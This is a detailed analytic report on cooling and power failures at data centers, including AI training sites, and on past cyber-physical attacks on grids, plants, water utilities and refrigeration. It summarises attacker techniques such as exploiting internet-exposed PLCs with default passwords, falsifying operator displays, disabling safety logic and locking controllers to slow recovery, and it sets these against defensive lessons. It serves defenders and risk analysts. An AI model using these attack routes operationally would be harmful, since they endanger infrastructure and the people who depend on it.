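Cooling at the AWS site took longer to recover than Coinbase did. SingleStore's *AWS Outage May 2026* reports that cooling returned to its earlier level at 1:50 PM Pacific time on May 8, more than 20 hours after the failure. In Sydney, services took longer to recover than cooling. The chillers were off for about three and a half hours, and most of the delay came from restoring software. The time needed to repair the cooling plant is therefore a poor guide to how long an outage will last, especially for customers who can move their work.

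A bad estimate of the repair time can make an outage longer. According to Particle.news, CME did not switch to its backup site near New York because early information suggested that the problem in Aurora would be brief.

### When accidents destroy hardware

Overheating in these cases mostly caused downtime. Microsoft said it turned servers off partly to protect them from damage. SingleStore, a database vendor, writes that the AWS failure physically damaged servers, but Coinbase describes a protective shutdown. In status updates copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), AWS reported a loss of power during the overheating. SingleStore's summary is not enough evidence that servers were damaged.

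Fire is much more destructive. In September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire as workers removed it from a South Korean government data center in Daejeon. The battery had gone into thermal runaway, an uncontrollable chemical reaction that produces a great deal of heat and can spread to nearby batteries (Texas A&M Engineering, 2026). According to the Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), the fire disrupted hundreds of systems, including emergency services, and injured staff. The government permanently lost hundreds of terabytes of data.

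A fire like that would also destroy any checkpoints stored in the same building, and the developer could lose months of work on a training run.

### Causes across the industry

The most useful recent statistics come from Uptime's 2025 survey, reported by Donnellan and colleagues. Half of operators had suffered an outage with some impact in the previous three years, the lowest share since 2020. About one in ten of those outages was serious or severe. Power problems caused 45% of operators' most recent impactful outages, down from 54% the year before. Only 96 operators answered that question, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points and the drop may be partly chance. The most common power faults were in UPSs, followed by transfer switches (which move the load between power sources) and generators.

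People contribute to most failures. In a 2026 Uptime survey, 92% of respondents said human error had played at least a minor part in their outages. The most common error was failing to follow procedures, as happened in Aurora. In the 2025 survey, 87% of operators with a recent impactful outage thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it.

An increase in fires is compatible with the improving trend, because there are many more data centers than before and the total can rise while the average site becomes safer. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reports rising numbers from a register of energy incidents, and Donnellan and colleagues also find that major fires have gradually become more frequent.

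Uptime's list of ten major outages in 2025 includes three ransomware attacks, two fires and the CME cooling failure. Uptime attributes the cooling failure to a procedural error and neither fire to an attack. The list comes from public reports, which miss many incidents, but it suggests that attackers mostly disrupted businesses through their IT systems rather than the physical plant.

These figures mostly describe ordinary data centers. Donnellan and colleagues write that how often and why large AI training sites fail is not yet well understood. Some developers built such sites quickly, with designs like those of cryptocurrency mines and relatively little backup, although newer sites tend to have more backup.

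The clearest AI case is the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs Nvidia servers for OpenAI. Tom's Hardware reported that winter weather in early 2026 disrupted the liquid cooling and took several buildings offline for multiple days. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* says that the campus went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

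AI workloads also wear out the equipment that powers them. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts. Several described small gas engines whose cranks had broken off, and one said that turbines had cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. Some operators installed batteries to smooth the load and had to replace them within months or even weeks. An anonymous source who works on financing told Malik that some sites were running only about 80% of the time, which would mean 73 days of downtime a year. That estimate may not be typical, but if it is roughly right for some sites, an attack that stopped one of them for half a day would barely show in its annual record.

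### From accident to attack

Accidents can show that a physical failure is enough to stop computation. Losing five chillers shut down two halls in Sydney, and the result would have been the same if an intruder had disabled them. But accidents can't show how often an attacker could cause such a failure, and there are reasons to expect attacks to be both more damaging and less likely to succeed than accidents suggest.

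An attack could be worse than an accident because an accident normally leaves some safeguards working. An attacker might also falsify temperature readings or interfere with repairs. The Sydney team could trust a restarted chiller to stay on unless something else went wrong, but an intruder who still had access might turn it off again. CME's managers misjudged how long the repair would take even though nobody was trying to mislead them, and false readings could make such a mistake more likely.

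Unlike lightning, an intruder needs a password and knowledge of how the plant works. Security staff may notice the break-in or the intruder's later efforts to learn about the plant. An intruder who changes a setting without understanding the plant may only trip an alarm or start a spare pump. Staff also practice for equipment failures, and many of the skills they learn, such as running a chiller by hand, help against an attack.

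Public accounts also overrepresent accidents in which the safeguards failed, because incidents that the safeguards contain, such as a chiller restarting properly, don't get long public reviews. Uptime keeps a confidential database of incidents at its members' sites, and most of the entries never led to an outage. Someone who read only about Sydney, Aurora and Virginia would overestimate how often a single fault, accidental or deliberate, brings down a data center.

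### Telling sabotage from malfunction

Data Center Post's *Closing the Cyber-Physical Gap in Data Center Security* suggests the Sydney failure was probably a cyber-physical attack. Its author, Michael Schumacher, is a sales leader who promotes sensors that monitor equipment independently of its controllers. He argues that several redundant chillers were very unlikely to fail together without mechanical damage, and that the chillers had not received the control signals needed to restart their pumps. An attacker who had changed the restart logic could have produced the same result. Schumacher offers no forensic evidence and concedes, "We don't know exactly what happened in Sydney."

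The improbability argument works only if the chillers failed independently. But they had all been through the same voltage dip, and a flaw in their restart software could have affected many of them in the same way. The pattern is good evidence of a shared cause, but that cause could be a software flaw or tampering.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of sabotage after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is under sabotage than under malfunction. If one in 1,000 failures of this kind were sabotage, and the Sydney pattern were twice as likely under sabotage as under malfunction, seeing that pattern would raise the chance of sabotage only to about one in 500.

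Other evidence favors a malfunction. OnMSFT's *Microsoft 365 and Azure face outages in Australia, root cause revealed* reports that the same storm caused outages at Oracle Cloud and NetSuite, so the trigger was real. That doesn't rule out altered restart logic, but an attacker would have had to wait for a voltage dip to see any effect. The interlock explains why the last five chillers would not start, and Davis had seen a similar failure elsewhere. Malfunction is by far the better explanation, although outsiders can't exclude tampering completely.

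Investigators could distinguish the two with several kinds of evidence:

- They can compare the controllers' programs and settings with trusted copies stored elsewhere. An unexplained difference would suggest tampering, though a contractor may simply have forgotten to record a change.
- Login and configuration records show who altered the system and when, provided that an intruder could not edit them.
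- Independent sensors of the kind Schumacher recommends can show whether a pump's motor really drew current. They would reveal a false display, but a motor that never started looks the same whether the restart logic was badly written or maliciously changed.
- The manufacturer can expose an identical chiller, running the original software, to the same voltage dip. If it fails to restart, no attacker is needed to explain the outage.

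*When Cyber Meets Concrete*, from the consultancy BRG, similarly advises operators to examine physical, environmental and cyber records together. Some of these records may not exist, because many older controllers keep no error logs. In that case, finding no trace of an attack does little to rule one out. Staff rushing to restore cooling may also reset a controller and erase any records it held.

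An unexplained failure shouldn't be treated as suspicious until investigators have such evidence. Shortly after the Virginia failure, The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia, knocking Coinbase offline* attributed it only to a shortfall in cooling and did not explain the shortfall. Stories of deliberate attacks need the same scrutiny. VentureBeat describes three cyberattacks that supposedly overheated data centers, without giving a source for any of them. In one, the Stuxnet malware supposedly wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian data center in 2019. Stuxnet did damage Iranian centrifuges, but they were enriching uranium, and the damage happened about a decade earlier.

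## Past attacks on power grids, factories and safety systems

Intruders have cut power to hundreds of thousands of people, stopped turbines and wrecked machinery by tampering with industrial control systems (ICS). They attacked utilities and factories, but AI data centers use many of the same kinds of devices, including breakers, motor drives, UPSs and programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The table lists the main cases with a reported physical effect.

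| Attack | Way in | Physical effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, Australia, 2000 | Radio links | Sewage spills | About two months |
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | USB drives | About 1,000 centrifuges lost | Months or years |
| Steel mill, Germany, 2014 | Office email | Damage to a furnace | Not public |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Office email, then remote access | Blackout for 225,000 customers | 1 to 6 hours |
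| Ukraine, 2016 | Office network | Blackout in part of Kyiv | About an hour |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Business network | Two emergency shutdowns | Not public |
| Heat and power plant, Poland, 2025 | A wind farm's network | Turbine stopped | Brief |
| Water utilities, US, 2026 | Controllers exposed to the internet | Pressure loss, flooding | 90 minutes in one town, longer in others |
| Power plant, UK, 2026 | Not public | Plant offline | Four days |

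### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, but an early version may have been active by 2007. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the worm traveled on USB drives, probably through contractors who worked there.

Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges by infecting the PLCs that controlled their motors and occasionally changing the motors' speed. A centrifuge separates uranium gas by spinning it extremely fast, and the wrong speed strains the rotor. While Stuxnet changed the speed, it sent normal readings to the operators' screens, so the staff had no reason to intervene and no record of anything unusual when centrifuges broke. The sabotage was even harder to spot because the centrifuges were an unreliable design that often broke anyway.

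The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated from inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed, in late 2009 and early 2010. Iran had spares and continued to enrich uranium. Ralph Langner, a German control-system engineer who analyzed the Stuxnet worm's code, argued that the attackers could have destroyed many more centrifuges at once but preferred slow, unexplained losses. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the US and Israel had built the worm. Most researchers accept this, although neither government has acknowledged it.

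An attacker would find it harder to hide overheating in an AI data center. The servers report chip temperatures through different software from the building's controls, so if the cooling display showed a normal temperature while thousands of chips slowed down, someone would probably notice within minutes. This depends on the people who monitor the servers talking to the people who run the cooling.

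### fast16 and false results

*fast16* (2026), published in April by the security company SentinelOne, describes sabotage software whose main components date from 2005. The software altered high-precision calculation programs while they were running so that they produced wrong answers. It also spread to other computers at the same facility, so that a scientist who repeated a calculation on a second machine would get the same wrong answer.

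A second analysis, *Fast16*, published on security.com, concludes that the software targeted simulations of nuclear weapons. It interfered only with full-scale runs, and only when the simulated material was as dense as uranium in an imploding bomb. It contained code tailored to up to ten versions of the programs it attacked, which suggests that someone followed the target's software updates for years. The security expert Bruce Schneier considers it almost certainly the work of a state and "probably US in origin" (Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*). Both analyses are based on the code, which shows the software's purpose but not which results it spoiled.

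fast16 was not a cyber-physical attack in the usual sense, because it touched no plant. It was, though, an attack on expensive scientific computing, and SentinelOne calls it a harbinger of sabotage against such workloads. Someone who wanted to set back an AI developer might do more harm by quietly corrupting a training run than by stopping it, since a stopped run can restart from its last checkpoint.

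### Ukraine's power grid

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut power to more than 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They used legitimate passwords to open circuit breakers remotely, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems. Investigators traced the break-in to malicious email attachments that employees had opened months earlier. From the office computers, the intruders collected the passwords that let them reach the control systems through the companies' own remote access.

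The attackers also made recovery harder. They erased operators' computers and corrupted the firmware of devices that pass commands to substations. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2016), a blog that summarized the official findings, they also used the remote management interfaces of uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) to schedule them to disconnect. As a result, some of the staff trying to restore power lost power themselves. Someone also flooded a call center with calls, so customers had trouble reporting the outage.

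Crews restored power in one to six hours by driving to the substations and manually closing the breakers, which still worked. Replacing the corrupted devices took much longer, and the companies ran parts of their networks by hand for months.

SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing center, published *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* in 2016. The report does not address who was responsible. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this attack and others. Researchers call the group Sandworm. Russia denies involvement.

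Sandworm attacked again in December 2016, at a transmission substation near Kyiv. This time the attackers used software that could send commands to circuit breakers using the grid's own protocols, without a person clicking through an operator's screen. Part of the city lost power for a little over an hour, until staff restored it manually. The attackers also used a module meant to disable protective relays, but it had no widespread effect, according to the online catalog Cyber Escalation Atlas.

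Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the security company Dragos, later argued that this module was the most important part of the attack. In his reconstruction, the attackers expected operators with blank screens to rush to reconnect the lines by hand. If the relays had been disabled, a surge during reconnection could have damaged equipment, and the outage might have lasted far longer than an hour. This is an inference from the code, but it would explain why the attackers targeted the relays after the power was out.

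In April 2022, Ukrainian officials and the security company ESET found Industroyer2, a newer version of the Industroyer malware, intended to cut power at high-voltage substations. Ukraine's computer emergency response team said defenders had stopped it in time. An earlier government document mentioned nine substations that had been temporarily switched off. An official later called this information preliminary, but it isn't certain that the attack had no effect. ESET and the Ukrainian team attributed the attack to Sandworm.

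### Triton

In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders targeted a safety system at a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its controllers were there only to shut down the process if temperature, pressure or another quantity became dangerous. The intruders moved from the business network to a computer that engineers used to program these controllers, then tried to install their own code on them. A physical key switch could have blocked the change, but staff had left it in the position that allows programming.

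The plant shut down in June and again in August. Staff first treated the June shutdown as an equipment fault, and investigators found the malware only after the August shutdown. In August, the processors inside the safety controllers had compared their results and found a mismatch, so the controllers brought the plant to a safe stop, as they would for any internal fault.

The attackers probably didn't want a shutdown, because it exposed them. If their code had worked, they could have stopped the safety system from reacting to a real emergency, perhaps one they had caused through the ordinary controls. Nobody was hurt. The US Treasury blamed a Russian government research institute in 2020, and prosecutors later unsealed charges against one of its employees.

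### Two older cases

Maroochy, a district of Queensland, Australia, had about 140 sewage pumping stations that communicated by radio. In early 2000, Vitek Boden, a former employee of the contractor that installed the controls, used a computer and a radio to send them false commands. Over about two months, pumps failed, alarms did not sound, and some 800,000 liters of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel. The attacks ended when police stopped Boden's car and found the equipment. A court sent him to prison, so the attribution is very firm.

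In its 2014 annual report, Germany's information security agency described intruders who used deceptive emails to enter a German steel mill's office network and then moved to its production network. Controls failed, workers could not shut down a blast furnace properly, and the plant suffered massive damage. The agency said the attackers knew industrial controls well, but it named neither the mill nor a suspect. The attack is one of very few reported to have caused serious physical damage, and outsiders have never been able to verify the agency's account.

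### Poland's energy sites

On December 29, 2025, during snow and freezing weather, attackers in Poland struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, is one of the most detailed public accounts of such an attack.

The wind and solar farms used internet-facing devices for remote access that required only a password. Once inside, the attackers damaged the controllers that let the grid operator monitor and command each site. The operator could no longer see or control the sites, but the turbines and panels kept generating. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. Even the loss of all 30 sites would not have destabilized the Polish grid that day.

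At the large heat plant, the attackers had been stealing data for months. They tried to erase computers across the company's network, but security software detected and blocked the program they used.

A smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 residents fared worse. CERT Polska took more than three months to reconstruct how the intruders reached it, and describes the route in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. They started at a wind farm and moved into a private cellular network that linked the grid operator to its customers' equipment. There they found one of the heat plant's controllers, which still had its factory password. They spent about a week studying the plant's network, then stopped several PLCs and locked them with new passwords. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down.

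Operators reset the PLCs and reloaded backups of their programs, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The attackers stayed on the network for more than two hours after the operators began this work. The reset also erased the PLCs' logs.

Contractors were doing maintenance that morning, so the plant assumed they had made a mistake. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about other attacks on the same day. Sabotage is normally an unlikely cause of an unexplained failure, as it was in Sydney, but a wave of confirmed attacks nearby makes it much more likely.

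Investigators disagree about which group carried out the attack, though both suspected groups have been linked to Russia. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers largely matched those of a group that The Hacker News (2026) links to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Dragos' *ELECTRUM* attributes the attack with moderate confidence to the group behind the 2015 and 2016 blackouts in Ukraine, which would mean the GRU. CERT Polska also saw similarities to Sandworm's tools but considered them too general to settle the question.

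### Sweden and Britain

In April 2026, Sweden's civil defense minister, Carl-Oskar Bohlin, disclosed a failed attack on a heat plant in the west of the country. Reuters' *Swedish power plant targeted by pro-Russian group in 2025, government says* (2026) dates it to spring 2025. Bohlin said it failed "because the security systems in place worked" and that the group had ties to Russian intelligence, according to MCAC's *Sweden thwarted 2025 pro-Russian cyber attack on thermal power plant* (2026). He didn't name the plant or explain which systems had worked, so defenders can learn little from the case.

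The longest recent outage at a power plant was in Britain, where a small plant went offline for four days in July 2026 after a cyberattack (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). The Telegraph newspaper reported that Iran-linked hackers were responsible (Stan, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*), but a newspaper report is weaker evidence than a published investigation.

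### Exposed controllers in the United States

The 2026 attacks on US utilities needed less preparation than most earlier ones because the attackers looked for PLCs that anyone could reach over the internet. The FBI, the NSA and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) warned of such a campaign in April in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and expanded the warning in July. The agencies attribute the campaign to a group affiliated with Iran. An earlier campaign, which began in November 2023, compromised at least 75 devices.

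The attackers copied programs from programmable logic controllers (PLCs), altered or deleted parts of the code, and falsified what operators saw on their screens. Some changes disabled alarms and shutdown logic, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone noticing. At one site, the altered program still performed its normal functions but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. A few victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

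A wave of attacks on water utilities in at least seven states followed at the end of July, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Intruders changed the PLCs' passwords and network addresses, which locked out the operators, and some utilities had flooding or lost water pressure. CISA (2026) said the attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. It later counted more than 100 exposed systems that attackers had targeted in July alone, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

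The FBI and EPA did not name a culprit for the July wave. More than 30 of the affected water systems were in Minnesota, and CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026) described an Iranian role as one possibility under investigation. The timing and methods fit the earlier campaign, but changing a password on an exposed device is easy enough that many other groups could have done it.

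On November 30, the security company Palo Alto Networks described another campaign against water and energy companies in the US and Britain. It attributed this one to CyberAv3ngers, the Iran-linked group also behind the 2023 attacks. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reports that the group has moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety processes.

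### Volt Typhoon and access kept for later

Intruders who are able to shut down a plant may wait before doing so. Microsoft gave the name Volt Typhoon to a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported that the group had broken into the IT networks of American communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, and that in some cases it had kept its access for at least five years.

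The group mostly used stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on its victims' computers, so its activity looked much like ordinary maintenance. The agencies judged that the targets made little sense for spying and concluded that the group was preparing to move from IT into operational technology (OT) and disrupt it during a crisis or war. They listed tampering with the ventilation and air conditioning of server rooms as one possible result.

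Volt Typhoon's access is well documented, but its purpose is an inference, and China denies both. There is no public evidence that the group has ever caused a physical disruption. A count of past disruptions may therefore understate what attackers can already do, and a lack of disruption is only weak evidence that a network is safe. Attackers who break into an AI developer's network might wait years to disrupt it, until the developer's computing power matters most to them.

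### Where intrusions start

Security guides often advise companies to watch their IT networks because most attacks on industrial plants begin there. The attacks in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, the German steel mill, Triton and the large Polish heat plant all support this advice. In each case the intruders spent weeks or months in ordinary computers, which gave defenders time to catch them, as happened at the Polish plant.

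The newer cases fit the pattern less well. The attackers on US water systems connected directly to PLCs without first going through an office network. CISA says that even well-secured utilities may have cellular modems that a vendor installed and nobody recorded. The intruders at the smaller Polish plant got in through another company's wind farm. Maroochy and Stuxnet are older exceptions to the pattern.

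AI data centers have strong reasons to protect their IT networks, so an attacker may prefer one of these other routes. An attacker could bypass even the best office security through a vendor's modem on a backup generator. A site with its own batteries or generators may also have a data link to its grid operator, as the Polish plant did. The FBI and EPA suggest private cellular networks as one way to isolate equipment from the internet, but CERT Polska advises owners to trust such a network no more than the internet. An owner can follow both recommendations by using a private network and preventing the devices on it from connecting to each other.

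### Process knowledge

Stopping a plant takes much less skill than damaging it. The attackers in Ukraine opened breakers, and those in Poland switched controllers off. They needed to know which devices mattered, but not much about electrical engineering. The attackers in Poland failed to connect to some motor drives, which CERT Polska attributes to incomplete scouting.

Stuxnet's developers had to understand far more, including how a particular centrifuge fails, how operators would respond and what normal readings looked like. The New York Times reported that they tested the worm on real centrifuges of the same type. Boden had helped install the system he attacked. The German agency said the steel mill's attackers also had detailed knowledge, although it isn't clear whether they meant to damage the furnace.

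An attacker needs little process knowledge to stop computation in a data center, since turning off the cooling pumps is enough. The largest losses, such as years without a large transformer, require damaging equipment, which takes the most skill.

Data centers may be easier to learn about than Natanz. Chillers and cooling units are commercial products with public manuals, and large operators build many nearly identical halls, so an attacker who understood one hall might understand hundreds. In the 2026 campaign against US utilities, attackers also stole PLC programs, which describe how a plant works. Operators should guard these files and their engineering drawings as carefully as passwords, because an intruder can use them to learn how a facility works.

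### Independent protection

The Triton attack is the best evidence that separate safety equipment limits harm. The attackers reached the safety controllers, but an internal check still shut the plant down safely. In the 2016 Kyiv attack, the protective relays stayed in service and there was no lasting damage.

Both cases also show that attackers deliberately target safeguards. The attackers in Poland disabled protective relays at two sites, and the Iran-linked group removed shutdown logic from American PLCs. That logic was easy to remove because it was in the same program as the ordinary controls. An interlock in a separate, locked device would have survived the change, as would a mechanical interlock, which has no program to alter.

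The closest equivalent to a refinery's safety system in an AI data center is the thermal shutdown built into each GPU. A refinery owner will gladly lose a day's production to avoid an explosion, but if an attacker only wants to stop an AI developer's computation, the attack succeeds once the chips turn off.

### Manual operation

Manual operation did more than any security product to shorten the blackouts in Ukraine, and it also helped in Minnesota. Workers in Braham noticed a malfunctioning well, isolated the affected system and restarted the plant from a backup in 90 minutes, according to ASIS's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Plymouth disconnected the compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations and ran the sites manually. The FBI and EPA list the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined how badly each utility was affected.

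Braham also had time to respond because its water tower normally holds enough for two days, so residents never lost service. When a liquid-cooled rack loses its cold water, operators may have only about a minute, which is too little time for anyone to reach a pump and take it over by hand.

Manual operation can't keep a training run going through such an attack, but it can shorten the outage that follows. Once the servers are off, staff can start pumps and chillers from their local panels and bring halls back one at a time. They might run the pumps at full speed, which wastes energy but needs no fine control. They would need enough people to do this, as the night shift in Sydney ran out of time even without an attacker. Staff would also have to disconnect the equipment from the network first, or the attacker could switch it off again.

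Writing about the Kyiv attack, Slowik warns that people who reconnect power by hand under pressure may rely on protective devices that no longer work. A data center crew should test its relays and chiller cutouts before restoring full load, even though this lengthens the outage.

### Attacks on recovery

Attackers have deliberately hindered repairs in almost every recent case. In Ukraine they erased computers, and they corrupted devices that took months to replace. In Poland they reset network equipment and gave it unreachable addresses, and in the US they locked utilities out of their own PLCs. These steps require no knowledge of the industrial process and are often easy to automate.

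This lesson applies to AI data centers more strongly than the others do, because most of the lost computing time comes from waiting for repairs. Suppose an attacker stops the pumps in one hall and staff can restart them in an hour. If the attacker also locks the controllers and the operator needs three days to get clean replacements, the hall loses 72 times as much computing time. The attackers who hit Ukraine's grid were also interested in UPSs, which is a particular concern because a data center's UPSs protect its servers as well as its control room.

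Backups of controller programs reduced the delay at the smaller Polish plant and in Braham. The FBI and EPA tell utilities to check backups for malicious logic before restoring from them. Backups also have to be available when the network is down. A copy that staff can reach only through the building management system is of little use after an attacker has erased that system.

The Polish operators restored their turbine quickly by wiping the PLCs, but this destroyed evidence of what the intruder had changed. Because the attacker was still on the network, the operators could easily have lost the turbine again. A data center operator under pressure to restart a costly training run would be tempted to do the same. If a spare controller is available, staff can install it and keep the old one for investigators.

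## Attacks on cooling, heating and building controls

No cyberattack is publicly confirmed to have stopped a data center through its cooling or power controls. The few candidates, including the Sydney outage and VentureBeat's unsourced stories, are unconvincing. The lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring, because an operator might keep such an attack quiet or mistake it for a fault.

The closest real cases to an attack on a data center's cooling or building controls are attacks on refrigeration, district heating and building automation. Refrigeration and heating systems use many of the same kinds of pumps, valves and heat exchangers as a data center's cooling plant. The largest attacks on these systems so far took place in October and November 2026.

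### Supermarkets in France

On the night of Sunday, October 11, 2026, intruders changed the defrost settings on refrigerators at about 700 French stores, causing them to heat the food inside. Defrosting is a normal function in which the controller warms the refrigerator's cold coils from time to time to melt the ice that builds up on them.

*Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report from CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency response team, lists six large retail groups among the victims of the attack. The attack also affected several small butchers, a slaughterhouse and some cooperative food factories. Fires broke out in at least 15 cases. CERT-FR also links the attack to interference with small hydroelectric plants, which had moderate effects.

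Early estimates of the number of stores affected and the losses were much too low. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cited a count of about 300 stores in one group and fewer than 100 in another. French television put the losses at several million euros, according to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026), but by November 13 the French government's information site put them at several tens of millions for the food alone (Vie publique's *Cyberattaques contre des supermarchés*). If the food lost was worth €20 million in total, the average store lost nearly €30,000 of it.

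The intruders didn't need much skill. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ruled out a sophisticated attack and blamed basic security failings, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*. *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français*, on the French technology site Developpez.com, reports that more than 1,300 store control dashboards had been publicly accessible from the internet for months and that 85% ran outdated software with known flaws. More than half of the world's exposed dashboards were in France, which may explain why the first wave did so much damage there.

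DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026), an analysis by a company that tracks internet infrastructure, adds that the affected systems still had their default passwords and settings. The attackers may not have needed malicious software, because the controllers carried out valid commands from an unauthorized person. This makes such attacks hard to detect, since an intruder who changes a defrost schedule leaves much the same record as a technician who does. Defenders have to check who made the change and when.

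### The second wave

Dutch supermarkets also had trouble in October, according to ABC News' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026), but the attacks did not spread widely until the night of November 1. DomainTools Investigations lists incidents that night in Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, Ireland, Estonia and Portugal. By November 3, companies in Romania, Germany, Finland and Italy had reported incidents too, and British authorities had confirmed attempted break-ins at meat-processing businesses. The next day, the European Commission and several EU security bodies jointly called for immediate protective measures.

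The second wave also reached France's national blood service. Martin (2026) reports in *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration* that intruders raised the temperature and defrosting thresholds in cold rooms at three of its sites. The service's monitoring and alarms quickly detected the change. Staff regained control of some of the equipment, shut down the rest and moved the products stored there to other facilities. The service lost no blood or samples.

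This is the most useful case for defenders because the attackers changed the settings but did no lasting harm. The supermarkets had much larger losses from what seems to have been a similar attack. The blood service had alarms that still worked when the controllers had the wrong settings, staff who could respond, and somewhere else to put the blood. Like many of the retailers, it said that it was not a direct target and that the attack had reached it through a supplier of refrigeration equipment.

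### Who was responsible

On November 9, France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The unit, better known as CyberAv3ngers, carried out the 2023 attacks on American controllers. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called the operation the first large-scale cyber sabotage on French soil (Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026)). Iran rejected the accusation as malicious and baseless (Xinhua's *L'Iran rejette les accusations françaises d'implication dans une cyberattaque* (2026)).

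CERT-FR gives four pieces of evidence linking the attack to the unit. The attackers had also used their servers to probe other industrial equipment, with techniques the unit is known to use. They found their targets with a search tool that the unit regularly uses. A propaganda outlet associated with the unit publicized the attack on October 13, and investigators found traces of Farsi on the attackers' servers. The overlap in servers and techniques is the strongest evidence, because many other people use the same search tool, anyone can plant traces of Farsi, and the attack was already in the news by October 13.

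Two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, had claimed responsibility for the attacks on November 4. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos*, notes that both groups had taken an interest in this kind of equipment well before October. But the claim came more than three weeks after the first attack, and everything DomainTools Investigations found in the groups' video was already public. DomainTools considers neither the groups' claim nor the French attribution independently verified.

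Romania's national cybersecurity director described the incidents as technically unsophisticated and did not suspect a state. Their lack of sophistication isn't strong evidence against state involvement, because a state has little reason to use an advanced method when an easy one works. The campaigns against US utilities that American agencies attribute to Iran also relied on exposed devices.

Stefan Soesanto, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Lucerne, raised the better objection that much of what the French report says about the IRGC seems to come from US sanctions announced in 2024, so it isn't clear how much new intelligence France has (Johnson (2026), in *EU votes Wednesday on sanctions against Iran over French fridge hacks*). This weakens the case against the named officers more than the case against their unit, since the latter rests mainly on the servers.

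France's evidence covers only the October attack, for which Iran is the most likely culprit. By November the method was public, and DomainTools Investigations thinks almost anyone who found the devices could have used it. Nobody has shown who was behind the second wave that month, which may have been the work of the same unit, the pro-Russian groups or imitators.

France wanted EU sanctions within a month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *France accuses Iran of cyberattacks on supermarket fridges, seeks EU sanctions*, and the EU scheduled a vote for December 9. Johnson's sources expected travel bans and asset freezes for three IRGC members. Soesanto put the likely impact at "close to zero" because IRGC officials are already heavily sanctioned.

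### The American warning

On November 5, CISA, the FBI and other US agencies urged critical infrastructure operators to protect their cooling systems. *Harden cooling systems now, feds warn critical infrastructure operators amid attacks* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agencies named healthcare, transportation, food and chemicals as sectors that widely use remotely monitored cooling. They warned that intruders could force units to heat and defrost continuously, which could ruin stock and make the equipment dangerous.

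The agencies told owners to find every system reachable from the internet, remove remote access they don't need, and secure the rest with strong logins and current software. None of this advice is specific to refrigeration, so a data center operator could give the same instructions to whoever runs its building management system (BMS).

The United States may have had a similar attack. In August, freezers and refrigerators at several stores on US military bases unexpectedly began to defrost or heat. Johnson describes this as a hack, but Matishak wrote in November that the Defense Department's inspector general and others were still investigating the malfunctions and that any link to Europe was unclear.

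### Destroyed compressors in Israel

The attackers in France mostly ruined food, but earlier in 2026 an intruder at an Israeli food producer destroyed refrigeration machinery by manipulating the plant so that liquid carbon dioxide, its refrigerant, flooded the compressors. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes the case, one of about forty incidents in Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026).

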